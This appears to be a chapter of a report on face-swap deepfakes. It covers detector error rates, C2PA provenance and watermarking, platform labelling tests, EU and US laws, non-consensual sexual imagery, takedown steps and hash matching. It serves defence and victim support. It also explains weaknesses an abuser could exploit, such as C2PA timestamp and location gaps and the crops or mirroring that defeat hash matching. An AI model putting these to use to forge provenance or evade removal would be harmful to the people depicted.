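| Real | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged videos, or 1.8%, are fake. Automatically removing every flagged video would remove 55 real videos for every fake. The detector could still be a useful first filter, because it reduces the number of videos people have to check by about 95% and misses only ten fakes.

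The same detector is much more informative about a video that someone already has good reason to suspect. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of a flag if the video is fake, divided by the chance of a flag if it is real:

0.90 / 0.05 = 18

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. On the platform, the odds of a fake start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them to 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. If a journalist has other evidence that makes a swap as likely as not, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

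A second detector with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would flag 81 of the 90 fakes and about 250 of the 4,995 real videos, so about 24% of the videos flagged twice would be fake. But if it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, about 2,500 real videos would remain and only 3% would be fake. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, which gives 324, is justified only if the detectors' mistakes are independent.

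A negative result needs to be weighed in the same way, by dividing the chance of no flag for a fake by the chance of no flag for a real video. For the detector in the example, those chances are 10% and 95%, so the ratio is about 0.11 and a negative result makes a swap considerably less likely. BitMind's system, set to flag only 1% of real videos, misses 76% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its ratio is 0.76 / 0.99, or about 0.77, so a negative result is almost no evidence that a video is genuine.

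An ordinary viewer's opinion that a clip is fake is weak evidence. In Hashmi and colleagues' study, people seeing a Detection Challenge clip for the first time judged 46.6% of the fakes and 27.6% of the real clips to be fake, which gives that judgment a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

In the report, an examiner should compare two specific explanations, for example that someone replaced the face in the recording and that the recording is genuine but was compressed by a platform, and state how much better the observations fit one than the other. The court, editor or bank should then decide whether the recording is fake, because they usually know more than the examiner about the other evidence in the case.

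Suppose an examiner finds another person's eyebrows in four frames, an ear that doesn't match genuine photographs, and high scores from two detectors. The examiner might report that these findings give strong support to a face swap, mainly because of the eyebrows and ear. The report should list the frames, photographs and scores, and mention that the two detectors may share training data. If the examiner had found only the two high scores in a heavily compressed copy, "limited support" or "inconclusive" would be more accurate. A numerical likelihood ratio makes sense only when the error rates come from tests on similar recordings.

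An examiner who finds the target video can draw a much firmer conclusion, because anyone can compare the two recordings. But a report of "no signs of manipulation found" should describe what the examiner could have detected in a copy of that quality.

The report should also give the version and date of each detector, because detectors become outdated. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of BitMind's system on material from generators that were not in the oldest version's training data. The AUC for video rose from 0.864 with the oldest version to 0.936 with the newest. If a test is inconclusive, it may therefore be worth testing the recording again later, provided someone has kept the original file.

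## Checking where a recording came from

Provenance checking relies on a record that a camera or program attached to the file when creating or editing it, whereas detectors look for faults in the picture itself. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which built on earlier projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials, and they can accompany photographs, videos, sound recordings and documents.

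### One photograph, from camera to publication

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a minister at a rally. Under C2PA, the camera records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the time and the camera model. It also calculates a hash, a number of fixed length that depends on every byte it covers. SHA-256, one of the hash functions C2PA uses, gives a number 256 binary digits long. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

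The camera then hashes the assertions too, collects the hashes in a short claim, and signs the claim with a secret number, its private key:

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can confirm the signature with the matching public key, but the public key can't produce a new signature. The camera adds a certificate that connects the public key with the signer, much as a certificate does for a secure website. The signature and certificate are normally stored in the picture file.

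A viewer's software makes three checks:

- It recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the recorded one.
- It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the claim.
- It looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If someone swaps the minister's face, the picture fails the first check. If they also put the new hash into the record, the old signature no longer matches, and they can't make a new one without the camera's private key. They could sign the altered record with their own key, but the certificate would belong to a different signer, probably one that isn't on the list.

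The newspaper's picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, which also changes the hash. An editing program that supports the standard therefore checks the camera's record, lists the edits in a second record, adds a hash of the edited picture and signs the result. The camera's record stays in the file as an "ingredient". The newspaper's publishing system can add a third record in the newspaper's name.

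A viewer can fully check only the last record, because the published file no longer contains the original pixels. For the earlier stages, the viewer has to trust that each program checked the file it received. Apple (2026), which has built a rival system, objects that a viewer can't detect a failure along this chain. The chain also has a gap if someone edits the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard. If the edit is a crop, C2PA treats the next signer as vouching for it. A face swap could go unrecorded in the same way, so the record's reliability depends on how much the last signer knows about the picture.

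### Watermarks that lead back to a record

A screenshot is a new file without the old record. An invisible watermark can survive because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, the software makes a secret pattern w of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and adds a small multiple of it to the brightness x:

marked pixel = x_i + a·w_i

To look for the mark, the software subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each result by the matching value of w, and averages the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products almost cancel. If a million pixels have a standard deviation of 50, the average is typically within about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05, of zero. A mark that changes each pixel by one brightness level raises the average to about 1, twenty times as much. Even if compression removed three quarters of the mark, the remaining 0.25 would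 still be easy to detect. Current systems use trained neural networks, partly so that the mark can also survive resizing and cropping.

The software can use several patterns to write a binary number into the picture, adding a pattern for each 1 and subtracting it for each 0. The number can point to a copy of the full record stored online. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds much less information than a signed record but can last long enough to reconnect the picture with that record. C2PA also allows fingerprints, which don't change the picture. The software calculates a rough description of it and searches a database for a match.

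Examiners have to read a recovered record with care, because a recompressed copy no longer matches the recorded hash. If someone swaps a face in a watermarked broadcast, the watermark in the rest of the frame may survive and lead to the broadcaster's genuine record, which could help an examiner find the target footage. But a website that simply displayed the broadcaster's name beside the copy would make the swap look authentic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends watermarks for information that isn't critical to security, such as a pointer to the record.

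### "Made by AI" and "taken by this camera"

Some marks identify a picture as synthetic, and others identify it as a photograph. Apple uses a separate technology for each. Its iOS 27 software labels AI-generated pictures with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026), while an optional camera mode signs real photographs. A C2PA record can identify either kind of picture because it has a field for how the content was made.

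"Made by AI" marks depend on the software's maker choosing to add them. OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and SynthID to its images and runs a public checker for them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the checker gives no definite answer when it finds neither, because both can be lost. Open face-swap programs such as DeepFaceLab add no mark.

| Result of the check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
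|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a trusted camera | The camera signed this picture, which hasn't changed since | Whether the scene was real |
| Valid record from a known publisher | The publisher released this version | Whether someone deceived the publisher |
| Valid record from an unknown signer | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it | Almost everything else |
| Record or watermark from an AI tool | The tool made or edited at least part of the picture | Which part, and whether the face changed |
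| Record that doesn't match the file | Something changed after signing | Whether the change was a swap or a harmless edit |
| No record or watermark | Almost nothing | Whether the recording is genuine |

The likelihood ratio used for detectors shows why a missing record is weak evidence of a swap. If 95% of the genuine clips on a platform have no record, and no swap has one, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which barely changes the odds. But if a broadcaster signs 98% of the clips on its own website, the ratio for a clip with no record that was supposedly downloaded from there is 1/0.02, or 50. Organisations that impersonators often target therefore have good reason to sign everything they publish. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial that the UK government began on some of its own material in October 2026.

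### When the signature is wrong

In 2025 a photographer known as Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign pictures it hadn't taken, including an AI-generated one. Nikon paused its signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that, despite the pause, cameras that already had certificates could still sign pictures and online checkers still accepted them.

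Revoking a certificate works only if checkers look for revocations, and C2PA makes that step optional. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined the AI picture from the Nikon months after the company revoked the camera's certificate. Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

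Their independent security analysis found other weaknesses in the standard. An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without detection. C2PA lets people remove details such as location for privacy, so Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the part of the file that the hash protects. This also lets someone insert a false location. Records can also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

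Golaszewski and colleagues found faults in how C2PA uses cryptography, but none in the underlying cryptography itself. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right when a C2PA record has no other evidence to support it, but an examiner can still use the record as a lead, for example by asking the named photographer for the original file. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the changes the team suggested. Version 2.4, from April 2026, contains no further fixes.

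Apple's system, Reference Image, avoids some of these problems. It arrived in September 2026 on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The sensor signs the pixels before the phone's operating system receives them, so malicious software on the phone shouldn't be able to substitute another picture. Apple's servers then develop the signed data into a viewable photograph. The phone also collects a secure timestamp about every 15 minutes and another after each photograph. If the timestamps before and after a photograph are 14:00 and 14:12, it was taken between those times. Apple says it can revoke fraudulent pictures without revealing who took them.

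These are the company's own claims about a very new system. The mode produces photographs, so it can't be used to verify a video. Developers quickly pointed out that a phone can photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The signature would be correct even if the screen showed a face swap.

Only some devices sign their recordings. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to do so, in October 2023. Google's Pixel phones had C2PA signing a generation before the iPhone had any equivalent, according to The News International's *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security* (2026). Apple's version is optional and launched with restrictions in China and the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026). Canon (2026) began offering a signing system for its EOS R1 and EOS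 R5 Mark II in May, to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most genuine recordings that reach an examiner will therefore probably have no signature from the device.

### What platforms keep and show

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

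Indicator, an outlet that covers digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that autumn. The platforms correctly labelled 169. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes how Indicator repeated the test in spring 2026 with more than 200 new items. Most of the platforms had improved, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

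*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and covers more generators. The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers uploaded them to four platforms in September and checked for labels a day later.

| Test | Platform | Share labelled |
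|---|---|---|
| Indicator, spring 2026 | LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each |
| | YouTube | About 50% |
| | TikTok | About a third |
| | Instagram | 14% of images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| | YouTube, videos only | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| | TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| | X | 7 of 17 (41%) |

A different choice of tools doesn't seem to fully explain Instagram's improvement. Indicator had used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September Instagram labelled all five files made with those companies' tools, but five files are too few to estimate a rate. Instagram and YouTube still put some labels only in a post's description.

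When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone. The ones that remained were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could read, which suggests that the watermarks survived better than the attached records. TikTok consistently added records of its own labels to the files.

Automatic labels were less common on other people's posts. The same team searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and elections, and identified 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. The researchers counted any realistic synthetic scene as a deepfake, not just face swaps, and may have missed the most convincing ones. None of these upload tests used open face-swap software, whose output would have carried no signal for the platforms to detect.

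### Duties to mark synthetic media

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks on its output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. These rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code, published in June, gives practical steps for following the rules but is voluntary.

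*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. That extension has now ended. Breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Material published before the rules applied doesn't need a label.

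The Commission's July guidelines treat changes to a face as manipulation rather than ordinary editing. A face swap that could pass as genuine will therefore usually count as a deepfake, even if its maker didn't mean to deceive anyone. A visual effect in a film probably won't, because audiences expect it. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the personal exemption could cover many people who make and post deepfakes on social media. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't directly require them.

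The *California AI Transparency Act* is taking effect in stages. It was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, moved the date to August and extended the law to platforms and cameras.

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers that the law covers | Disclose AI-generated images, video and audio |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data and show it to users |
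| 1 January 2027 | Sites offering AI code or models for download | Stop distributing systems that don't comply |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and recorders | Build in machine-readable provenance data |

From January, large platforms will have to let users view or download provenance data instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). That would forbid what all eight platforms did in The Washington Post's test. Each violation carries a $5,000 civil penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains.

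According to the National Law Review, the rule for download sites covers those that offer a generative system's source code or trained weights to Californians, so it could affect open swap software. It won't add marks to the output of copies people already have. A fraudster has no reason to obey a labelling rule, and a label doesn't undo the harm of a sexual deepfake.

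## Sexual images made without consent, and getting them removed

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The pictures can be real, face-swapped or synthetic in some other way. Nobody has a reliable count of how many are face swaps, because researchers usually count swaps together with nudified photographs and other AI-generated pictures, and they can't see most of what people exchange in private chats.

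### Who is depicted

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual material. They classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images. Posters wanted faces swapped into pornographic footage, nudified photographs, altered body parts and short sexual clips. The board had 42,234 threads between November 2024 and September 2025, so the sample implies about 36,000 such requests. The number of people depicted may be quite different, because several requests can concern one person. Most of those depicted seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

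Celebrities are more common subjects when people pay. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests posted on a large platform for AI-generated images between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for pictures of a real person, or for a small add-on model that can draw that person repeatedly. Women were the subject of 289, and actors and actresses were by far the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly explicit, 23 of them involving women. More may have been intended for explicit use, because a buyer can order an add-on model with innocent example pictures and then use it to make explicit ones. The platform banned requests for real people in August 2024, but they continued.

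A site's rules also affect who appears on it. Another forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied allows fakes only of well-known adults, so a count from that forum would make the problem seem to affect mainly celebrities.

In South Korea, the people depicted were often from the same school as those who made the images. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of Telegram chat rooms, exposed in 2024, whose members collected pictures of women and girls from their own schools and communities and turned them into sexual images. Reporters traced victims, including teachers and pupils under 18, to more than 500 schools. In September 2024, 6,000 women protested in Seoul against lenient courts and inactive police. There had already been mass protests over hidden cameras in 2018, and chat rooms whose operators extorted sexual images from women were exposed in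 2019.

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) cites a count of 35,545 sexual deepfakes showing 26 members of the US Congress.

| Evidence | Finding | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan sample, 2024–25 | 86.1% of opening posts asked for sexual fakes | Face swaps, nudified photographs and other synthetic images |
| Paid requests, 2023–25 | 323 for real people, 24 of them explicit | AI-generated images and models of all kinds |
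| South Korean chat rooms, 2024 | Victims at more than 500 schools | All synthetic sexual images |
| US Congress | 35,545 images of 26 members | Sexual deepfakes, with no breakdown by technique |

Surveys can reach people who never appear on a public forum, but they often use an even broader definition. In a 2019 survey that Cha and colleagues cite, 43% of women in Seoul reported direct or indirect exposure to digital sexual violence, a term that also covers real photographs and hidden-camera footage. The survey also predates today's tools that need only one photograph.

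### What those depicted report, and whether proof of fakery helps

People depicted in these images describe emotional distress, humiliation among people they know, damage to their reputation and financial costs. Some also face stalking and harassment, because those who post the images often add a name or other identifying details. Many withdraw from online life, which Ding and Suresh call a "gendered chilling effect". Others don't report the abuse because they expect to be blamed for it or can't face a long legal process. Cha and colleagues add that the abuse has become harder for the person depicted to notice, because someone can make a fake from a school photograph instead of having to hide a camera in the room.

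Ding and Suresh argue that detection and labels do little about these harms. They examined a 2024 report on synthetic media by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose general recommendations are mostly for provenance records, detectors and labels. These measures suit fraud and political deception, which work only if someone believes the fake, but many sexual fakes are already visibly fake. Some programs stamp their output as fake, and people post the results with captions saying the images aren't really of the woman they appear to show. One maker of such images argued that the women could simply say "It's not me, this has been faked". Ding and Suresh answer that the images still humiliate and silence the women, and cite a study of public attitudes in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional didn't make them seem less wrong.

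They find two other gaps in the recommendations. Filters that compare images with police databases work for sexual images of children, which are always illegal, but a filter can't detect from a picture whether an adult consented. Blocking certain words in written prompts does nothing when a nudifying program needs only an uploaded photograph.

The argument about humiliation is convincing. The claim that viewers can usually spot a fake is weaker, because Ding and Suresh infer it largely from the small training sets of older programs such as DeepFaceLab. As swaps become more realistic, more people will need to prove that an image is fake.

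Proof that an image is fake can help when someone with power over the person depicted believes it is real. A school may be about to discipline a teacher, or a former husband may produce a video in a custody dispute. Finding the original footage could settle either case. Proof can also weaken blackmail that depends on an employer or family believing the picture, although it won't help someone who fears the humiliation itself. In a US prosecution, which offence applies depends on whether the image is real. Someone who only wants a platform to remove an image doesn't need to prove that it is fake, because US law requires platforms to remove both real and synthetic images.

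### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has a criminal part and a part on removal. The first makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online if

- the person didn't consent to its publication,
- the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting,
- it isn't a matter of public concern, and
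- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is under 18. When the image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months in prison, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

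A digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. This could exclude some of the images that concern Ding and Suresh, such as a crude swap or one with "FAKE" printed across it. The part on removal doesn't repeat this test and covers any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person that someone published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, tells businesses that this includes digitally altered images. A person depicted in an obvious fake therefore has good grounds to request its removal even if a prosecution would probably fail, though a platform might dispute this.

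### Posting after MrDeepfakes closed

The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, after President Trump had indicated he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down and said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the withdrawal. The site had more than a billion views by 2023, according to Ding and Suresh.

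Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether these two events reduced activity elsewhere. They collected weekly figures for the 48 weeks to 30 September 2025 from 4chan and two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted posts and, on the two unnamed sites, contributors who hadn't posted for two months.

To estimate what would have happened without the events, they used a method called synthetic control. For each category of fakes, it finds a mixture of the site's other pornographic categories that followed the same course before the vote:

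expected posts = w₁ × category 1 + w₂ × category 2 + …

The weights w add up to 1, and none can be negative. Suppose 70% of the weekly posts in one category plus 30% of those in another closely matched the weekly number of fakes before the vote. If those two categories later have 1,000 and 2,000 posts a week, the expected number of fakes is 700 + 600, or 1,300. If the site actually has 2,000, the gap is 700.

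A gap can also arise by chance, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary category, as if the vote had affected that one instead. They ranked the categories by how much worse the match became after the vote. A category's p-value is its rank divided by the number of categories, which is the share of categories whose match worsened at least as much.

| Site and category | Average gap in posts per week | Rank | p-value |
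|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and Website B's AI-generated category gained 11 more than expected. No category showed a statistically significant fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved and grew, as it had after earlier closures. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

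The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure didn't suppress sexual deepfakes on these sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increases. On Website A, posting began to rise above the expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. That was about when the UK's Online Safety Act began to require risk assessments from such sites, and the data can't separate the effects of the two laws. AI tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would have increased posting in the AI categories but not in the ordinary ones used for comparison.

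Former MrDeepfakes contributors probably can't account for all of Website A's increase either. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts with pictures or videos over about seven years, averaging roughly 134 a week. Even if all that activity had moved to Website A, it would explain less than a fifth of the gap, unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier before it closed.

The result for Website B is especially hard to interpret because its "AI-generated" category can include wholly invented people. Its "fakes" category, for pictures altered to look like someone else, barely differed from its expected level. For 4chan, the p-value of 0.10 is the lowest possible with ten categories, and the whole site had been offline for eleven days just before the vote.

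The data also end almost eight months before 19 May 2026, when platforms had to start removing images on request, so the study can't show whether that duty works, although it suggests where it may fail. Website A offers no formal way to request removal and appears to ignore the requests it gets. Posts on 4chan disappear within days anyway, often after other users have saved the pictures. Website B seems to comply with most requests.

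### How to get an image removed

The person depicted can use the US procedure, or authorise someone else to do so.

1. **Save the evidence.** RAINN, a US organisation against sexual violence, recommends keeping screenshots, links, account names, dates, threats and any earlier reports. BCSTH, a Canadian association of women's shelters, adds the comments under the post and the names of those who wrote them, and suggests storing copies in more than one safe place. The person depicted should also keep a copy of the image, because a hash-matching service may need it. Sexual images of children are an exception. Copying or forwarding one can be a crime even when the purpose is to report it, so an adult who finds one should save only the link and account details.
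2. **Report the image to the platform.** A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The person doesn't need an account with the platform.
3. **Allow 48 hours.** Within that time the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC advises platforms to give every request a number, which is worth keeping.
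4. **Complain to the FTC if the platform fails to act.** FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to the agency's Take It Down complaint site. The form asks where the image is and what happened when the person tried to get it removed, and one report can cover up to five images. People can also complain about a platform that has no removal process, or that makes them open an account to use it.
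5. **Register the image for hash matching.** Adults can use StopNCII, a free service run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline. For images of under-18s there is a similar service, Take It Down, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This step doesn't have to wait for the others.

The duty covers most sites and apps built around users' own posts, including messaging apps, but not email services or internet providers. If a site ignores the request, Google can still remove the page from its search results, which makes the image harder to find.

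The FTC advises people who are being blackmailed to report the threat to the police and the FBI, refuse every demand, stop all contact and tell someone they trust. They should save the messages before blocking the sender. They should also be cautious about companies that offer to solve the problem for a fee. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of one such company, Digital Forensics, at the FTC's request. The FTC (2026) accuses it of misleading people into believing it would identify the criminals and end the blackmail.

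### How hash matching works

StopNCII calculates a hash of the image and shares the hash, but not the image, with participating platforms. The platforms compare it with the pictures users post and block any match. People can register a hash before anyone posts the image, so StopNCII can also help when someone has only threatened to publish it.

The hashes in provenance records are no use for this, because any edit changes them completely. A platform looking for copies needs a perceptual hash, which stays almost the same when the picture looks the same. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter than the one to its left, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Nine cells in a row give eight digits:

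| Version of the picture | Brightness of the nine cells | Hash | Digits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 60, 75, 70, 90, 110, 100, 120, 95 | 11011010 | |
| Brightened | 60, 80, 95, 90, 110, 130, 120, 140, 115 | 11011010 | 0 |
| Recompressed | 41, 59, 76, 71, 88, 111, 99, 119, 96 | 11011010 | 0 |
| Left edge cropped off | 75, 71, 79, 93, 110, 101, 111, 113, 95 | 01110110 | 4 |
| Mirrored | 95, 120, 100, 110, 90, 70, 75, 60, 40 | 10100100 | 6 |

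Brightening and compression change the cells' values but not their order of brightness, so the hash stays the same. Cropping moves different parts of the picture into each cell, and mirroring reverses the row, so both change the hash.

The platform counts the digits that differ and reports a match if there are only a few. Eight digits are far too few for this, because an unrelated picture would differ from the original by at most one digit about 3.5% of the time. PDQ, a widely used open hash, has 256 digits, and platforms commonly accept up to 31 differences. A false match would be practically impossible if the digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, but real pictures are less random, particularly plain ones, so a person should still check doubtful matches. A higher limit would catch more edited copies but cause more false matches.

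Heavy cropping, mirroring, wide borders and collages can prevent a match, although platforms can store hashes of mirrored and cropped versions. Video is harder to match because a short clip may share few frames with the registered file.

The most serious limit for face swaps is that the hash identifies a picture rather than the person in it. If someone puts the same woman's face into a second pornographic video, the new video has a different hash, and she has to find, report and register it separately. Images shared in private chat rooms are harder still to deal with, since she can't register an image she has never seen. An edited copy may also fall outside the legal duty to remove "identical" ones, so it is safest to report each altered version.

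### Enforcement and wrongful removal

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. The week before, it had written to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifying tools, because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

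It may be hard to penalize the nudifying companies that received letters. The Act covers services that regularly "publish, curate, host, or make available" non-consensual images, and a company might argue that it only sends a picture back to the user who ordered it. Even a company that fully complied would only have to remove images on request, and could continue to make new ones.

Before the Act passed, civil-liberties groups objected that platforms would remove lawful material, and its text supports that concern. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful, but it risks a large penalty if it wrongly leaves one up. With 48 hours to decide, the safer choice is usually to remove the image. The Act sets out no appeal for the person who posted it and no specific penalty for a false request. Someone could file such a request against a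 news photograph, a sex educator's video or an adult performer's own work.

These objections don't apply equally to every request. A platform can quickly recognise a sexual video and contact the person who says it shows her, and a wrongly removed video can usually go back up. If a genuine case stays online for another week, hundreds of people may copy the video. The short deadline therefore seems justified for sexual images, but Congress could have added a prompt appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without weakening the deadline. Platforms can still offer an appeal voluntarily, and publishing how often they reverse removals would help show how common mistakes are.

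### Making an image as an offence

The criminal part of the US Act applies to publishing and threats, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a sexual face swap and keeps it. In England and Wales, it was already an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including a synthetic one that looks like a photograph or film. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create such an image of an adult who hasn't consented, unless the maker reasonably believed that the adult had. The Act also made it an offence to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody does. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the accused wanted to humiliate anyone or sought sexual gratification.

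Both offences came into force in early 2026, soon after people had used the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised pictures of women on a large scale. The offences would cover many of the requests on 4chan if the person asking was in England or Wales, but it is difficult for the police to identify people on an anonymous board. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has fined 4chan under the Online Safety Act, and the site is contesting Ofcom's authority over it.

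The creation offence could be most useful in schools and workplaces, where the person depicted may know who made the image and the evidence may be on a phone. Victims can also go to the police before the image spreads.

### Changing photographs to spoil a swap

Image cloaking tries to prevent the swap altogether. Before posting a photograph, its owner runs it through software that makes changes too small to notice. The changes are designed to mislead the face-recognition network that a one-shot swapper uses to calculate the identity embedding. If z is the embedding and δ is the change to the photograph, the software looks for the δ that minimises

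cos(z(photo + δ), z(photo))

while keeping the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. If the cloak lowers this similarity from near 1 to 0.2, the swapper receives the description of what is effectively a stranger and draws the wrong face. *NullSwap* describes a cloak of this kind, which its developers trained against face-recognition networks without needing access to any face-swapping program.

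How well a cloak protects a photo depends on the software used to make the fake. A cloak made to mislead one recognition network may not mislead another, and compression by a social media platform can weaken it. DeepFaceLab learns from the visible pixels instead of an embedding. A cloak barely changes those pixels, so it should have little effect. It is also unlikely to stop a nudifying program, because that kind of program keeps the original face.

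Older photographs are an even bigger problem, because a swapper needs only one. Someone with 200 uncloaked pictures online who cloaks the next 20 still has those 200 exposed. Friends, schools and employers post pictures too, and a classmate can take a new one. Cloaking may give some protection to someone with very few pictures online, such as a child whose parents cloak every photograph from the start. Most adults would gain more from limiting who can see their existing photographs, although that won't stop someone who already has access to them.

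## Fraud on video calls and in identity checks

A fraudster can use a face swap to pose as someone the victim knows, to play an invented person for weeks or months, or to open an account in a stranger's name. An accounts clerk can check a video call by ringing the real chief executive, but someone in love with an invented person has nobody to ring. In remote identity checks, software often judges the applicant's face without human review.

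### A false colleague

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call that appeared to include the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had doubts at first but then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million (HK$200 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024).

Hong Kong police said the fraudsters in this case had recorded the videos in advance. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation, and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Many accounts instead treat the case as a live deepfake. *Shaking the Fake* (2024), a paper on detecting fake video calls, attributes it to "real-time deepfake techniques" and cites a news report. The police account is better evidence because the police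 were investigating the case themselves.

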